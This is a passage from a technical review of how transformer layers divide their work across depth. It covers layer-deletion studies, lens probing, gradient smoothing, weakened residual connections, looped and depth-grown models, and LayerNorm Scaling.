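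Jastrzębski and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in one network. Their measure of refinement comes from a first-order expansion of the loss. If a block adds a small vector F to the stream h, then

change in loss ≈ F · (gradient of the loss with respect to h)

The loss falls when a block's output F points partly against the gradient, as it did in every block. When blocks were deleted one at a time from a ten-block network whose representation never changed size, losing the first block was catastrophic. That block changed the residual stream by up to twice the stream's length. Most of the higher blocks made small changes, and deleting them had little effect. In a deeper network, the top blocks mainly corrected predictions on borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer.

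They concluded that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later ones refine them. The gradient measure fits both smooth refinement and averaging.

### Deleting layers from language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer and swapped each pair of adjacent layers, one at a time, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions on a million tokens of text, and deeper models were more robust. In the middle layers, swapping adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one, as both smooth refinement and averaging predict.

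Layers at either end of the model were much more sensitive. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic and left the models' predictions very uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage to the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. GPT-2 may be more robust because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, or because it has fewer parameters in each layer.

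*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an even smaller effect. Deleting any layer except the first raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, almost imperceptibly. This is compatible with losing 5 to 28% of top predictions. A small displacement changes the top prediction only where two tokens were nearly tied, so the share of changed predictions grows in proportion to the displacement, while the loss grows roughly with the square of the displacement.

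Pruning permanently removes layers to reduce the compute a model needs to run. *ShortGPT*, a 2024 paper by Men and colleagues, argued that many layers are redundant. That year, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but its maths performance fell. Liu and colleagues still cite both papers as consistent with averaging. Csordás and colleagues note that maths was the exception in every such study they reviewed.

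Pruning might hurt maths because maths needs composition, or simply because the answers are longer. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, while a written solution may need a hundred. If pruning gives each of those hundred tokens an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the solution, only 37% of solutions will avoid one.

### Whether later layers use earlier results

Deleting a layer affects the prediction both by removing that layer's update and by changing the updates of later layers, which now read an altered stream. To separate these effects, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed relative to its usual length. They did this on ten school maths problems and kept the largest change for each pair of layers, so that rarely used connections would still show up.

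Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on later updates. Skipping one in the second half affected later updates much less, but affected the prediction just as much. Layers in the second half therefore seem to make useful contributions that depend little on one another.

In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position, then looked at the effect on later tokens. Apart from a few layers at the very top, skipping layers in the second half of the model barely affected those later tokens. These layers seem to adjust the current prediction rather than compute results that later tokens can reuse.

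This independence is consistent with averaging, but small steps along a smooth path would also depend little on one another. The length of the residual stream may also explain part of the independence. In Llama 3.1 70B, updates shrink relative to the stream around the middle layers, so skipping a late layer changes the inputs to later layers less, whatever those layers compute. Removing an update that is perpendicular to the stream and 5% as long turns a later layer's input by only about 3 degrees.

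Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. When they measured the effects on later tokens, they found a few strongly connected pairs of layers, not always close together, that resemble the parts of an induction head. So some layers build on particular earlier ones, even if most pairs have little direct connection.

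Composition also predicts that models of different depths will match at the same layer number. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict each state in the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from each state in the 28-layer 1.5B model. States at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds to about layer 24 of the large one, not layer 14. Some of this match is unavoidable because both models start from the same tokens and finish by predicting the next one, so the middle layers are the most informative.

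### Whether harder predictions need more layers

Researchers can often read an easy prediction from a layer partway through the model. They use a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to that layer's state, or a tuned lens, which first applies a map trained for that layer.

Using the tuned lens on the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final prediction. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it near layer 20. In three-token factual answers, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

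If a model predicts common words in its early layers, it will be right early whenever the answer is a common word, which could explain some of the gap between determiners and nouns. But Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first time. The residual stream can also keep changing direction after the prediction has settled, as the state angles in Pythia-410M show. These later updates may strengthen the prediction or prepare information for other tokens.

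Csordás and colleagues found no greater use of later layers on harder problems. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later tokens, and compared this average across levels of difficulty, with 20 examples at each level.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and to versions that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. One of their measures is the relative depth at which updates switch from pointing partly against the stream to pointing partly along it. Each cell gives the base model first and the reasoning version second:

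| Model | Layers | Everyday language (HellaSwag) | School maths (GSM8K) | Contest maths (AIME24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

The switch happens at a similar relative depth in most cases, so it comes at a later layer in a deeper model. Training for long reasoning doesn't move it consistently. Hu and colleagues also conclude that difficulty has no real effect, although in the two largest base models the switch comes three layers later for both kinds of maths than for everyday language.

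Hu and colleagues' measures may be too unstable to reliably detect such a small difference, and they acknowledge some instability. The 7B base model switches much earlier on school maths than on the other two tasks. For one small reasoning model, the relative depth by a logit-lens measure is 0.75 on everyday language, 0.07 on school maths and 0.89 on contest maths.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* controls difficulty more tightly. Its puzzles describe a chain of two to ten family relationships, and the answer is always a single token, such as "daughter". In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

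The study also changed one relationship in each puzzle, then restored the original state at one token and layer to see when information about that relationship moved to other tokens. This generally began in earlier layers for longer chains. The study suggests that Hu and colleagues missed such effects because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty more loosely.

Fine-tuning on the puzzles gave clearer evidence of composition. In models whose weights were all updated, answers to longer chains emerged later in the stack, especially in larger models. These fully fine-tuned models did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relationships, longer than any in training, possibly because they had no spare layers. Models with small changes to only their attention weights solved those chains, but their answers did not emerge later as chains grew longer. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that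 small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation. Transformers can therefore learn to use depth for composition, but training on general text seems to encourage it only weakly.

### Groups of layers with different jobs

Layers can average their errors and still divide the work if they form groups. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages, based partly on their deletion results:

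| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features from the context | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around halfway up and peak at about 85% of the depth |
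| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the last layers |

The name of the third stage suggests averaging, and Lad and colleagues tested this idea on words ending in "-ing". They trained simple classifiers to predict the ending from neurons that promote or suppress tokens. Groups of neurons gave better predictions than any single neuron. This could be because the neurons average out one another's errors, or equally because each responds to different words.

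Gupta and colleagues found more direct evidence that the function of layers changes partway up the stack. They took a state from a model classifying the sentiment of a sentence and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the insertion was in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the insertion was beyond the transition. The later layers were selecting from options that earlier layers had already assembled.

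Each layer matters more if the layers are divided into groups that do different jobs. In a 32-layer model with four equal groups, deleting a layer removes an eighth of one group's job, instead of a thirty-second of a job that all the layers share. Swapping layers across a group boundary should also do more damage than swapping them within a group. Lad and colleagues found severe damage only near the ends of the stack, which fits their description of the boundaries as fuzzy.

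The Space Needle experiment shows the two groups of layers most clearly, but it used only one prompt. Liu and colleagues tried six Pythia models, and only the 12B model gave "Seattle" enough probability for the test to work. Restoring a single state recovered the answer better at some layers than at others, with no clear trend within either group. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layers hold redundant, noisy versions of the same information.

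The experiment can't really establish redundancy, though, because it restores states rather than updates. A restored state contains everything the earlier layers have added at that token. If one layer retrieved the fact, restoring any of the next several states could recover the answer, even if the layers between them contributed nothing.

Liu and colleagues also compared their result with published results for three other models, with 28, 44 and 48 layers, and found that the groups take up roughly the same share of the layers in each model. If that holds, deeper models have larger groups rather than more of them. This is consistent with the match between Qwen models at equal relative depth.

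Doubling layers' updates would test for averaging within a group more directly. Suppose six layers of a 12-layer group are deleted and the updates of the other six are doubled. If all 12 layers make the same correction with independent errors, the total correction stays the same size and its squared error only doubles. Doubling the updates of six layers from a different group should not compensate for the deleted layers.

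## Training methods and architectures that change how alike the updates are

Deleting or swapping layers shows how much disruption a trained model can tolerate. Testing whether aligned updates make a model better would require changing the alignment during training and measuring the effect on performance. A method called gradient smoothing comes closest to this. Other methods change how representations develop across layers as a side effect, which makes their results harder to interpret.

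### Averaging the weight changes of neighbouring layers

After each batch of training data, an optimiser changes the weights of every layer, normally working out each layer's change separately. Meng, Sugolov and Papyan (2026), in *Gradient Smoothing*, mix each layer's change with those of its neighbours. If u_l is the change to the weights of layer l (not the update Δh_l that the layer adds to the stream), they apply

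(1 − α) u_l + (α/2) (u_(l−1) + u_(l+1))

where α is the strength of the smoothing. Suppose the optimiser would raise a particular weight by 1 in every other layer and lower it by 1 in the layers between. Smoothing shrinks those changes to 1 − 2α, which is 0.8 when α is 0.1 and 0.2 when α is 0.4. If the optimiser would change the weight equally in all layers, smoothing has no effect. Neighbours can therefore still learn different things, but more slowly.

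Meng and colleagues measured the effect on paths in ViT-B, an image transformer, after 1,700 passes through CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They followed the token whose final vector the model uses to classify the image. With each 0.1 increase in α from 0 to 0.4, the average cosine between the updates of different layers rose and the line-shape score fell, which means the paths became straighter.

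Accuracy rose too, from 74.56% without smoothing to 75.44% at α = 0.1 and 75.62% at α = 0.2. The last two differ by only 18 test images in 10,000. Meng and colleagues give no accuracy for α = 0.3 or 0.4, where the paths were straightest, so their results don't show whether accuracy keeps rising with alignment. They warn that too much smoothing may remove useful differences between layers.

Smoothing also helped in other settings:

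| Task | Without smoothing | Best result with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, after reinforcement learning on a 1.5B language model | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| Image generation on CIFAR-10 (FID, lower is better) | 4.01 | 3.74 |

Each maths score is uncertain by about one point, and 57.6% is the best result from three smoothing settings. The evidence from language-model pretraining is stronger. With α = 0.1 and three random seeds, validation loss fell faster and benchmark scores improved in both the 24-layer and 30-layer models, with a larger gain in the 30-layer model. But Meng and colleagues measured path geometry only in the image classifier, so it is unknown whether the language models' paths became straighter.

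These experiments are better evidence than the correlation between coupling and benchmark scores, because the models share their data and architecture. They still don't isolate the effect of alignment, since smoothing also reduces noise. Part of every weight change depends on which examples were in the batch. If that part is independent between layers and equal in size, smoothing with α = 0.1 multiplies its variance by 0.9² + 2 × 0.05², or 0.815. A batch about 23% larger would reduce the variance by the same amount. Smoothing doesn't affect whatever the layers' weight changes have in common.

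Meng and colleagues found lower gradient variance in the 24-layer language model. They recorded the gradients before smoothing them, so the smoothing can't directly explain the lower variance. The smoothed model must have reached weights where gradients are smaller or vary less between batches. Less noisy training could therefore have improved performance, with straighter paths as a by-product. Comparing smoothing with an ordinary run on larger batches would help separate the effect of less noise from that of straighter paths.

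Smoothing also shortens the weight changes when neighbouring layers' changes differ, much as a lower learning rate would. At α = 0.1, it shortens unrelated changes by about 10%. Meng and colleagues restored the original lengths in both image experiments but not in the maths experiment.

They also prove that a smoothed training step can raise a lower bound on the average cosine between neighbouring updates, though the cosine itself may not rise. The proof needs a condition on the existing weights, because smoothing can slow changes that would have brought neighbouring layers closer together. The guaranteed effect is also small. With 12 layers and α = 0.4, smoothing is guaranteed to shrink the differences between neighbours' weight changes by at least 1.4%.

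### Weakening the residual connection

Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model of width 384 to predict the next character in a Shakespeare text. They changed its residual stream by multiplying it by γ each time a sublayer added its output. Each layer has two sublayers, so it keeps γ² of the stream it receives. An ordinary residual connection has γ = 1.

The last column of the table gives the CKA that adjacent layers would have if their outputs were unrelated, under the same assumptions as the earlier reference for effective depth:

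| γ | Stream kept per layer | Final validation loss | Effective depth | CKA of adjacent layers | CKA if outputs were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.46 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 1.76 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.35 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 3.35 | 3.22 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

A model that ignores context and predicts each character from its overall frequency gets a loss of about 3.35. So the states became more distinct only in models that had failed to learn. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the residual connection helps make the states similar, and that making them less similar can conflict with stable training.

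The lower loss at γ = 0.75 than at γ = 1 is misleading because the ordinary model reached a loss of 1.56 after 1,500 steps, then overfitted for the remaining 3,500.

More surprisingly, adjacent states at γ = 0.75 remain almost as similar as in the ordinary model, even though a layer's output shrinks to 6% of its original size within five layers. CKA would be only 0.31 if the layers' outputs were unrelated, so the layers must be writing back much of the pattern that the scaling removes. They didn't necessarily learn to do this, because CKA was also far above the last column in the models that failed, and even random layers roughly preserve the arrangement of their inputs. The residual connection alone therefore doesn't explain why the states are so alike.

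The experiment is very small, with one dataset and two or three seeds per setting. All the models used the same learning rate, so training at γ = 0.5 might have worked with a different one. Because the similarity measure is CKA, the results can't show whether the updates for individual tokens became more or less aligned.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer passes each vector through the same block of layers many times. One might expect identical weights to give identical updates, but each pass starts from a different vector. If a pass adds F(h) to the stream h, and J is the Jacobian of F, then

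next update ≈ current update + J × current update

The result depends on J. Suppose the vector would stop moving at some fixed point, and consider what one pass does to its offset from that point:

| Effect of one pass on the offset | Cosine between successive updates | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1 | Straight line to the fixed point |
| Halves and reverses it | −1 | Zigzag to the fixed point |
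| Turns it by 90° and halves it | 0 | Inward spiral |
| Turns it by 60° | 0.5 | Circle |

Every row could come from a block with shared weights, and three of the four paths converge.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that ran 32 times on average during training, and two closing layers, for a typical depth of 132 layers. The state that the block updates starts as a random vector, and the block also receives the token's embedding on every pass.

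Many tokens settled at a fixed point, although the training objective didn't require this. But "3" in a maths question circled, and "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. Starting from different random vectors produced the same kinds of path, which would be unlikely if the steps were unrelated. These are selected examples, viewed through the first six principal components, so they don't show how common each kind of path is.

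*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) measured successive updates directly. The steps within a loop typically shrank within 5 to 10 passes, and late in training the cosine between consecutive updates settled at about 0.5 to 0.65. These cosines correspond to angles of 49 to 60 degrees, much smaller than those between neighbouring layers' updates in most ordinary language models, although the paper describes the updates as becoming more orthogonal. If the updates kept turning in one plane, a token's representation would spiral inwards, completing a turn every six or seven passes. The paper's two-dimensional plots show tight arcs within each loop and larger jumps between blocks.

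Whether a path settles also depends on how many passes the model makes during training. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compared training with a fixed number of passes to training with a random number. Between the first and second passes, the state turned by about 11 degrees when the number was fixed, 10 degrees when it was drawn from two to four, and 5 degrees when it was drawn from one to six. The model trained on two to four passes took larger steps than the one trained on one to six, but its steps shrank more quickly. These are angles between states, so they show that the vector is settling but not whether it moves in a straight line.

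Looping can improve performance. After 180 billion training tokens, Geiping and colleagues' model scored 9.0% on GSM8K school maths problems, compared with 1.8% for a version that used the block only once. However, that version also did far less computation, with 8 layers instead of about 132. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) cites fairer comparisons, in which a few layers looped many times match a stack of separate layers of the same total depth on iterative reasoning tasks. These comparisons show that sharing weights need not hurt performance on such tasks, but not that aligned updates help.

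Even when the path settles, the repeated passes may not improve the model's predictions. In one of Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, and its predictions were as good after one pass as after 32.

### Growing a model by copying its layers

Some researchers start with a shallow model and deepen it during training by copying layers from the middle. The copies begin with identical weights and then diverge, so the finished model lies somewhere between a looped transformer and an ordinary one. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters in this way, adding four layers at a time. They compared an existing method, MIDAS, with their own variant, LIDAS:

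| Model | Validation loss | Maths word problems | Synthetic reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

The grown models reason better than the ordinary model at almost the same loss, and they depend more on their late layers. On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Models with the same depth and similar loss can therefore use their layers quite differently, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring what each layer contributes from how loss changes with depth.

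The grown models repeat a pattern every four layers. In MIDAS, the update from the first attention sublayer of a middle block is nearly perpendicular to the residual stream or points slightly against it, while the update from the last points slightly along it. Skipping the second layer of a block often changes the third layer's output most. Swapping whole blocks of four does relatively little damage, but reversing the order of four layers does much more. These results suggest that layers within a block build on one another, and that similar blocks repeat through the stack.

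If that is right, neighbouring layers should differ and layers four apart should resemble one another. Smoothing weight changes between immediate neighbours might then reduce useful differences between them. Liu and colleagues suggest that better language models may need architectures that encourage composition, and depth-grown models are a possible example. But Kapl and colleagues compared attention outputs with the residual stream rather than with one another, so their results don't show how aligned the layers' updates are.

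### Giving late layers more influence

In an ordinary transformer, each late layer's output is added to the sum of all earlier updates, so it has to be large to change the stream much. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that after L unrelated updates of length 1, the next layer needs an output about √L long to overwrite the stream. Longer outputs then make the stream longer still. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of 12 to 32 layers with all other settings fixed and found that deeper models had higher final variance and less effective layers.

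Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, tried to stop this growth with LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to each sublayer of layer l by 1/√l. In a model with 130 million parameters, it kept the final layer's output variance at about 25 instead of 175. It reduced perplexity from 26.7 to 25.8 in that model and from 17.0 to 15.7 in one with a billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50.

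A simpler and common practice, starting some of the weights at smaller values, gave about 70% of this perplexity gain at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million. The normalisation steps in such models usually have learned multipliers that could cancel the 1/√l factor, so the method mainly changes how training proceeds rather than what the model can compute.

LayerNorm Scaling also made adjacent states less alike. Most layers had an angular distance above 0.6 from their neighbours. By Sun and colleagues' formula, 0.6 would be an angle of 108 degrees, which means neighbouring states would point partly in opposite directions. But they rescale distances to run from 0 to 1 in a similar plot, so 0.6 may be a relative value. Either way, these are angles between states, so they don't show whether the updates became more aligned.

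An independent test by Kapl and colleagues found less benefit from LayerNorm Scaling. At 1.7 billion parameters, the method left validation loss almost unchanged, at 1.97 compared with 1.96 for the ordinary model. It lowered the score on maths word problems from 13.8% to 11.0% but raised the score on synthetic reasoning tasks from 34.8% to 44.4%. The model trained with it also reached its peak accuracy at an earlier layer than the ordinary model, which is the opposite of the method's intended effect.

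*LayerRoPE* (2026) changes the residual stream more radically, giving it a magnitude and rotation that depend on depth. Its design had the lowest loss at every depth tested, up to 512 layers, even when each method was run at its own best learning rate. Ordinary transformers stopped improving after 256 layers, and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. This shows that the plain residual sum can limit very deep models, but not whether the improvement comes from more aligned updates, less aligned ones, or better control of the stream's size.

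### Whether alignment itself helps

With gradient smoothing, models train better and their updates are more aligned, but no experiment yet shows that the alignment causes the improvement. There is also no good evidence that alignment hurts. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss while making neighbouring states less alike, but nobody reported its update angles. Depth-grown models improved as their neighbouring layers took on different roles, which suggests that immediate neighbours don't need to be similar for a model to perform well.

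A more direct experiment would keep the optimiser and architecture the same and add a small term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the cosine between updates, after subtracting each layer's average update. If performance rose and fell with the cosine across several model sizes, that would be good evidence that alignment itself matters.
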